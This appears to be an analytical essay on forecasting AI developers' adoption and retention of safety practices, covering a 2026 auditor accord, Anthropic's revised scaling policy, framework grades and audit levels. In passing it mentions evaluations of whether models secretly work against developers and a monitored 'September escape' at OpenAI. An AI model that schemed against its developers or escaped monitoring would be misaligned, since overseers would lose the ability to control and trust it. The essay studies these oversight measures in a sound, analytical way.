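Multiplying the ratios assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. Two newspaper articles based on the same press release should therefore share one ratio. Overlap is harder to notice when the facts look different. The six signatories of the White House accord agreed on December 3 to hire auditors within four weeks, and they probably accepted that deadline partly because signing a contract is easy. The short deadline and the ease of signing are therefore partly the same evidence.

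A forecaster can avoid double-counting related evidence by choosing the likelihood ratios one at a time, asking how much each new fact adds to those already counted. A practice's low cost might justify a ratio of 3 by itself, but only 2 after the forecaster has counted the deadline.

The base rate can also overlap with the likelihood ratios. If the base rate was calculated from public promises by chief executives, a forecaster should not raise the estimate much just because the practice in question has also been promised publicly by a chief executive.

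### Will a signatory hire an auditor by December 31, 2026?

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by that date. The forecast counts a company as a yes if it has engaged a named organization that holds no shares in it to assess either its models or its safety controls. The company, the auditor or the government must confirm this publicly by January 31, 2027; otherwise, the forecast counts the company as a no. The 52% average for the 2023 White House commitments is a suitable starting point because it also treats nondisclosure as failure.

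| Evidence | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average record on the 2023 commitments | | 1.08 | 52% |
| A public deadline four weeks away | 3 | 3.25 | 76% |
| The chief executive's signature | 2 | 6.5 | 87% |
| Low cost | 2 | 13 | 93% |
| No penalty for missing the date | 0.7 | 9.1 | 90% |

The ratio of 3 for the deadline is higher than the doubling suggested earlier for a date set by law, mainly because a company that accepts a date this close has probably already started looking for an auditor.

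The 2023 commitments had no penalty either, so the base rate already accounts for its absence, and the ratio of 0.7 for the missing penalty makes more sense as a correction to the ratio of 3. Together the two ratios multiply the odds by 2.1, which is reasonable for a near deadline that nobody enforces. A forecaster who thinks 3 is right without the correction should leave out the 0.7 and forecast 93%.

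Research on executive support suggested a more cautious ratio of about 1.5 for the signature. A ratio of 2 allows for the publicity of the signing. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, but this hardly weakens the evidence if he makes many of its daily security decisions.

The ratio of 2 for low cost adjusts the base rate, which averages easy promises with difficult ones, such as securing model weights. It applies only to hiring an auditor, not to acting on the auditor's findings.

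All four ratios are judgments, so it is worth checking how much the answer depends on them:

| Change | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 90% |
| Halve one of the three favorable ratios | 4.6 | 82% |
| Halve two of them | 2.3 | 69% |
| Halve all three | 1.1 | 53% |
| Start at 31% | 3.8 | 79% |
| Start at 41% | 5.8 | 85% |
| Start at 74% | 23.9 | 96% |

Halving any one of the three favorable ratios has the same effect on the forecast. It will be badly wrong only if all three are too high, which could happen if the forecaster generally gives public promises too much weight.

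The alternative starting points come from the 2023 record. Five of the 16 companies (31%) had outside red-teaming that went beyond a public event, and such red-teaming may be the closest precedent for an audit. The average was 74% for members of the Frontier Model Forum, which suits Google and Meta, and 41% for non-members, which suits SpaceX, the owner of xAI. A forecast of 90% for an unspecified signatory therefore represents a range of perhaps 80% to 95%.

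### OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced evaluators

A direct announcement can make most of this calculation unnecessary. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic cited the accord in *An update on independent evaluators* and wrote that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did not appear to have named an auditor by early December.

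OpenAI says its program fulfills its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible, but adds that the program falls short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

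These limits hardly matter for a question about hiring. A forecaster could put both companies at about 97%, leaving a 3% chance of a dispute over whether an evaluator counts as an auditor. If the question requires employee-level access, however, OpenAI's program would probably not meet the requirement.

The accord doesn't define an auditor, which makes a dispute possible. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For instance, a firm might review controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Goodfire is a borderline case because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work.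 Because the accord leaves these terms undefined, a yes is more likely but would be less informative.

### All six companies

If each of the six companies has a 90% chance of hiring an auditor and their decisions are independent, the chance that all six hire one is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If all six are certain to make the same decision, the chance is 90%.

Many of the likely causes of failure, such as a postponed date or officials losing interest, would affect all six. The political pressure also weakens if several companies are late together, and they would probably hear about a delay at the same time through the shared channel that Faisal describes. Other causes would affect only one company, such as a contract its lawyers don't finish or an auditor it hires but doesn't announce.

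Suppose there is an 85% chance that the pressure lasts until the end of the year, and that each company has a 98% chance of hiring an auditor if the pressure lasts and a 45% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance for each company is still 90%, but the chance that all six hire one is 75%. This is somewhat nearer to perfect correlation than to independence, which seems right for companies that made the same promise at the same meeting. The past record offers some support, since all seven of the best-known American developers published at least a draft safety framework by the Seoul deadline.

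If OpenAI and Anthropic have already met the criteria, only four companies remain. The same assumptions then give 79%, compared with 66% under independence.

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of companies with auditors, which is 5.4 out of six in every version. A regulator who needs only a rough count can ignore correlation, but it matters to anyone whose plan fails unless every company takes part.

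### A finished audit by mid-2027

A stricter question is whether a given signatory will have a finished outside audit of its safety controls, with a public summary, by June 30, 2027. The company has to hire an auditor, the auditor has to finish, and someone has to publish a summary. Because all of these steps must happen, the forecaster multiplies their probabilities instead of multiplying odds:

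0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, or about 23%

As with approvals inside a company, each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

The chance of finishing on time is only 50% because the companies have set no completion date, and their minimum standards are not due until the end of January, which leaves five months for a first audit. The chance of publication is also 50%, because under the accord auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and no one has promised a public summary. Changing both estimates to 40% would lower the combined probability to 14%, and changing both to 60% would raise it to 32%.

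Better information about a particular company can change the probability estimate a lot. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and says it will publish two reports. If the four months began with the announcement, they end in mid-March. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and NPR describes a recent outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development.

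For OpenAI, a forecaster might therefore use 97% for hiring, 75% for finishing and 85% for publication, for a combined probability of 62%. That estimate counts Apollo's reports as an audit. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. That covers an important part of the company's controls, but not all of them. If the question required an opinion on all the controls, even 23% could be too high.

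### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster averages it over many questions, and lower scores are better. Answering 50% to everything gives 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signatory hires an auditor | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All six do | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
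| One signatory has a finished audit and a public summary | 23% | 0.59 | 0.05 |

These forecasts were still open in early December 2026, except the hiring forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had arguably resolved yes. If those two count as yes, someone who recorded 90% for each company before its announcement would get a Brier score of 0.01 on each, while a forecast written after the announcement deserves no credit.

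The score also shows when the adjustments were worth making. If nine out of ten forecasts of 90% come true, the average score is 0.09. A forecaster who ignored the ratios and gave the base rate of 52% every time would score 0.23. But if fewer than 71% of the 90% forecasts came true, the base rate would score better, because the break-even point is always halfway between the two forecasts.

### Forecasts on Metaculus

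Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts on public questions, has hosted several questions about safety practices. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), 85 people gave a combined 2.5% chance that one of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The forecast later fell to 0.1%. No such announcement from that period is publicly known. If the answer is no, the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.0006 and 0.000001, where 0 is perfect.

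*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) was a related question about whether companies would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The site resolved it as no for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in January 2025.

Good scores on such questions are easy to get, because anyone who assumes that nothing unusual will happen is right most of the time. A good score in one period also doesn't carry over to the next. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the nine months after the 2026 deadline. These pauses might not have met the question's strict wording about all runs above a certain size, but they came much closer than a forecast of 0.1% might lead a reader to expect. That forecast covered only the last few months of 2025, so a forecaster who treated it as the chance of a pause in general would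 have been badly wrong.

Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked whether developers would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. The forecast fell from 10% to 0.5%. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers publicly agreed on the need for a slowdown. This was not the joint commitment the question required, but it came closer than the final forecast would suggest if read as the chance of a commitment at any time. The forecast covered only the period before 2026.

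The most relevant open question is *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), which covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The combined forecast that at least one model would go without such an evaluation has risen from 51% to 60%, and then to 75% by June 2026. The question resolves in January 2030, so nobody can score these forecasts yet. The latest one predates the Hugging Face break-in and the accord.

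A 75% chance that some model goes without outside evaluation and a 90% chance that a given company hires an auditor can both be right, because the first requires only one unevaluated model from any developer. If ten developers each had an 87% chance of getting every model evaluated, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would fail to do so would be about 75%. When a question asks about "every" company, a single exception makes the answer no. Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier* had a forecast of only 11% for collaboration on safety research at the start of 2030, which would be consistent with most developers collaborating.

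Forecasters can also use Metaculus forecasts as inputs. By mid-2026 its users gave a 34% chance that the US government would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029, up from 25% in late 2025. A forecaster could estimate the probability of adoption with and without a mandate, then weight the two estimates by 34% and 66%. The mandate would have to cover the practice in question, and it might not apply to developers in China.

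### What a few outcomes can teach

If none of the three companies paused in 2024 or 2025, those six company-years are weak evidence that the rate of pauses is low. Even if each company had a 39% chance of pausing each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no pauses in that period.

One traditional way to handle such records is the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no. It gives each company a 1 in 8 chance of pausing in 2026 and, if the companies' decisions are independent, a 33% chance that at least one of the three would pause. These estimates look sensible in hindsight, but the rule gives the same 1 in 8 chance to anything that hasn't happened in six tries, including things no company would ever do. A forecaster therefore still needs a reason to think the event is possible.

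Forecasters will learn less from the auditor pledge than they would from six independent outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives each company a 90% chance of hiring an auditor, another gives 75%, and all six companies hire one. If the companies decided independently, this result would be three times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. If they were certain to all make the same decision, it would be only 1.2 times as likely. The result would not show which ratio was right, because all six companies had the same deadline, similar signatures and no legal penalty. To learn how much a deadline raises the chance that a company keeps its promise, a forecaster needs to compare similar promises with and without one.

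A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each factor in a model. With four factors besides the base rate, this means at least 40 successes and 40 failures. AI developers make many decisions about safety, so a group of forecasters could collect that many cases over several years, especially if they included smaller practices and smaller companies. However, many of the decisions would be correlated, and the oldest would be out of date.

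For now, scores are more useful for finding large errors than for adjusting the ratios. If a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true only half the time across several unrelated practices, something is wrong, but if they come true 85% of the time, nobody can tell whether the method needs changing.

### Checklists and expert judgment

With so little data, a forecaster could weight every factor equally, using a checklist that doubles the odds for each favorable answer and halves them for each unfavorable one. For the auditor pledge, three answers are favorable (an executive backs it, it has a near deadline, and it is cheap) and one is unfavorable (delay has no penalty). The odds rise from 1.08 to 4.3, a probability of 81%. Choosing a ratio for each factor individually gave 90%. A single outcome can't show which method is better, and a yes would only slightly favor the 90% forecast.

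Psychologists have compared simple formulas with expert judgment since the 1950s, mostly in areas such as medical diagnosis and academic performance. The formulas have usually predicted at least as well as the experts, and even formulas that give every factor equal weight have often done well. One reason is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert may not. Most of those studies had many similar cases with known outcomes, which forecasts about AI developers lack.

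The study of experiments in American cities also supports using a checklist, which might have kept the forecasters from giving existing routines too little weight. But it would have helped only if whoever wrote the checklist had thought to include those routines.

Experts are more useful for supplying facts than for weighing them. Someone who follows the companies closely would know that OpenAI had named four assessors on November 16, which matters more than the whole checklist. They might also know that a company had already chosen an auditor or that its legal department objected to the contract. A forecaster can start with the probability from the checklist, change it only for a specific fact the checklist doesn't cover, and write down the reason. If the forecaster records and scores the probabilities from before and after each change, a few dozen forecasts may show whether the expert's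 changes helped.

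## Checking whether an adopted practice lasts

A company can adopt a practice by the date in a forecast and give it up a year later, so sustained use, the last of the four stages of adoption, needs its own estimate. When a practice doesn't last, usually either staff have stopped following a rule that is still official policy or the company has openly changed the rule.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, the gap between formal rules and daily work, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations adopt many rules because outsiders expect them to, and that following those rules closely can interfere with the work. Organizations avoid this conflict by keeping the rules separate from the work, which is easier when nobody inspects the work. This can happen at an AI developer even if its executives are honest. Safety staff may write a policy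 while training staff keep to a schedule, and it may be nobody's job to compare the two.

When a developer openly reverses a practice, there is a dated document that anyone can read. Decoupling, in which a developer keeps a policy on paper but doesn't follow it, is hard to see from outside. The best evidence on decoupling comes from industries where the government collects data on results.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

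In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the US chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. For more than a decade the program did not require outside audits, and the association was not known to have expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

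Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that US law requires facilities to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found evidence that members improved more slowly.

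Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, which complicates the comparison. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, before the program required outside certification. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut accidents by about 69%. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI developers behave similarly, practices that protect the developer will last longer than practices that protect outsiders.

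Programs with outside audits have a better record. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) found that US facilities certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that usually involves an outside audit, reduced their toxic emissions faster than other facilities. But some certified facilities implement the standard poorly, and Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) found that these did no better than uncertified ones.

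Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The six AI companies that promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026 have an arrangement closer to Gujarat's old one, because they would be hiring their own auditors.

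### The July 2026 safety index

Nobody collects the equivalent of emissions data for AI developers, so outside assessments rely mostly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts assigned the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
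|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

(The scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but the text of the index gives it a C+.)

The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed commitments to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

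Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute's two-page summary says that the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". Two of the indicators reflect the institute's advocacy. One gives companies credit for answering its own survey, and another for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A company could test its models very carefully and still decline to sign that statement. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, so a difference of a few tenths between two companies' scores means little.

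Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-source developers. It publishes its models' weights so that customers can build in the safety controls they need, and it sees an inherent risk in a few companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe. The objection is partly right, because one indicator covers whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that publishes weights can also publish a safety framework, as Meta did when its main models were open. Mistral promised a framework in Seoul and has not produced it.

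The finding about pause commitments is more useful to forecasters than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, clause by clause

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new clauses. Their comparison and the current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show the following changes:

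| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable | Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk |
| Careless rivals | A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival did without equivalent ones | Anthropic starts from a lower level and does more if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too |
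| Theft of weights by states | Anthropic would need stronger security at higher capability levels | Anthropic recommends this security to the whole industry but doesn't promise it |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic would write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals | The threshold is gone, and Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" at a higher one |
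| Current protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic promises to keep them whatever rivals do |
| Reports on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

The footnote about rivals had changed earlier. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Someone who compared the footnotes could therefore have seen the pause commitment weakening 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

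Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this wasn't enough to show that they were dangerous, and a slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company hoped. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, since the RAND report on protecting weights describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". The policy adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

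The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund think this is a good argument for the change. They were at first rather negative about the new policy but later viewed it more positively, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a commitment it won't follow. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency.

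Critics mainly object that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firm. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote that causing a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. A critic on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in conversation as an explicit commitment and said people should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

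Both sides can cite the old text, because its main promise was unconditional but the footnote added conditions. A forecaster should therefore read the whole policy and treat the weakest clause that applies as the real commitment. The critics' account of the conversations suggests that a company's own staff may also overestimate how firm a policy is.

### Rules that change shortly before they apply

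Anthropic dropped the demanding promises before it had to keep them. It wrote in its announcement that it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model did not cross the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was becoming harder. The new policy removed that threshold two weeks later. The rewrite must have been under way by February 10, so the difficulty reported that day didn't cause it, but the rewrite and the difficulty both show that the threshold was close.

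xAI did something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework came out in August without them.

Smaller changes at Anthropic fit the same pattern. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger security standard, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats came from large numbers of outside users, so the few employees who could steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

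These are only a few cases, and people notice a change more when it comes at a convenient moment. The cases still justify a higher estimate of the chance of reversal when a burdensome duty is about to apply for the first time. The protections that Anthropic already had in place survived the February rewrite, which suggests that a practice is more likely to last once the company has implemented it and found the burden acceptable.

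### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, "highly capable" means that AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that it has doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Under the policy, Anthropic will also try to match any better safeguard a competitor has introduced at a similar cost, though this may not require a delay.

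No clause in Anthropic's policy requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is when a pause would hurt the company most. Under the policy, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The other developers' clauses are less detailed. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had backslid on its commitments. One reviewer found that all the developers' policies let a company apply its own rules less strictly if its rivals are less careful.

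Such clauses link the companies' decisions. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of relaxing a safeguard in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one does so, which would permit the other four to follow. They may not, but a forecaster should expect reversals to come in groups. A developer's good record is less reassuring if its policy depends on what other developers do.

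### Grades for the published frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is a study by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Its researchers scored all 12 published frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best clause from any framework for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

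The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the study measured what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The scores also predate Anthropic's February rewrite. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, but the full scoring is public. The study ranks some companies differently from the safety index because the index also counts research and other conduct. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind in the study (21% against 20%), while Google DeepMind gets a clearly better grade in the index.

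The study's treatment of wording is its most useful part for a forecaster. Phrases such as "may consider" earned fewer points than firm promises, and most frameworks use them for major decisions such as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause never needs to reverse anything, so a weak framework can stay unchanged for years and look more durable than a strong one, which attracts criticism for every revision.

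Most frameworks also don't name anyone who would object if staff ignored them. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audits. Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that decoupling is easiest under these conditions.

### Signs to watch

New versions of a policy are the easiest sign to follow, but the number of versions shows little. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. According to its change log, at least five of the revisions loosened or dropped a specific requirement, and at least five added one (some did both). In July 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped promising unredacted risk reports to all ordinary staff and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, but it also began requiring public disclosure of redactions. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the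 July version as current. The company publishes marked-up copies that show most changes, and a forecaster should check them for "will" changed to "may", longer deadlines and new exemptions.

How well a rule is protected also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so its scaling policy remains voluntary. A developer can change the framework it publishes under SB 53 if it publishes the new version with a justification, but a practice that exists only in a voluntary policy has even less protection.

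Exceptions are harder to find because companies seldom report them. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Admitting such small lapses suggests that someone was checking for them. For a forecaster, it is more worrying when a developer reports no exceptions over several years, or when an exception becomes the new rule.

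Departures matter when the person who leaves was responsible for the practice and the company doesn't name a successor. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team about six months after Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work. But people change jobs often in this industry, so the loss of one safety researcher usually means little.

A practice has passed its hardest test if it has delayed a release. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares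 rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do the company great harm.

None of the clauses that require a delay seems to have applied, so the decision shows what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do in November, not what its rules can make them do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's steps toward slower development as voluntary actions. This evidence would lose much of its value if the leaders changed. The decision also shows that a company can drop a promise and still do some of what it had promised.

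Progress on optional goals is a weaker sign of the same kind. Anthropic publishes a list of non-binding goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company planned to build a system by January 2027 that finds weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as outside bounty hunters do, and that it finished in October. But Anthropic both sets these goals and judges whether it has met them.

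### What outside audits could verify

An auditor with access to a company's records could detect much of the decoupling that outsiders can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that auditors interview staff and examine training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of safety decisions and models' internal workings. With access to allocation records, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting the 20% of computing power it had been promised.

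The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At the higher levels, they accept less without verification and examine the whole organization.

| Level | What it offers | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, proposed as the minimum for all frontier AI | Yes |
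| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Greater confidence than level 2, with fewer assumptions | No |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

Until level 4 is possible, a favorable audit leaves some chance that the company hid something important. The audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks of a new release, so the paper recommends that they expire when the facts behind them change.

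Anthropic's policy calls for an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers procedural compliance and not outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time without judging whether the risk was acceptable.

Auditing a company against its own policy can reveal decoupling but doesn't prevent an open reversal, because the company can change the policy before the auditor arrives. Audits may even make reversals more common, since a developer that can no longer quietly ignore a burdensome rule has to follow it or drop it. An increase in open reversals after audits begin therefore wouldn't prove that safety practices had weakened, because some of the dropped rules may have had little effect before. To guard against both decoupling and open reversals, an auditor would need to use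 a standard that the company can't change, or report what the company has removed from its policy since the last audit.

### Estimating a yearly chance of reversal

The July index gives a rough starting point. Five of its companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By June 2026 these frameworks had been in place for almost ten company-years in total, and four of the five companies had weakened a pause commitment. That is about 0.4 reversals per company-year, or a 33% chance that a given company reverses such a commitment in a given year. None of the five had withdrawn its framework altogether, and the rule of succession puts the yearly chance of a given company doing so at about 8%.

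These two rates are a reasonable range for most practices. The rate should be near 33% for a practice that could stop the company's main work and near 8% for one that mostly requires publishing a document. Both rates are based on the same few companies, which also influence each other, so they could easily be wrong by half.

As an example, consider whether OpenAI will drop or narrow its August 2026 requirement to monitor training and tests that involve tools. Monitoring uses a lot of computing power but doesn't normally stop the work, so 20% is a sensible starting estimate. The signs then change the odds in the same way as in a forecast of adoption, and the ratios are again judgments:

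| Evidence | Ratio | Odds of reversal | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Monitoring detected the September escape, and OpenAI then stopped training | 0.5 | 0.125 | 11% |
| OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if rivals are less careful | 1.5 | 0.19 | 16% |
| OpenAI fired two specialists in monitoring | 1.2 | 0.225 | 18% |

The specialists are Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led a well-known 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. The ratio is small because OpenAI has other staff who can run the system.

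If the rule were reworded so that OpenAI "may" monitor these runs, that change would itself narrow the requirement, and the question would resolve yes. A smaller change, such as a longer time limit for responding to alerts, might double the odds and raise the estimate to 31%.

The forecaster also has to allow for decoupling, in which staff stop following a rule that remains in force. If the chance of that is 10%, the chance that OpenAI still has the rule and follows it after a year is 0.82 × 0.9, or about 74%. An auditor who found the monitoring records complete might reduce the 10% to 3%, which would raise the combined chance to about 80%. The audit would not change the 18% chance that OpenAI drops the rule within the year, because OpenAI could pass the audit and drop the rule a month later.
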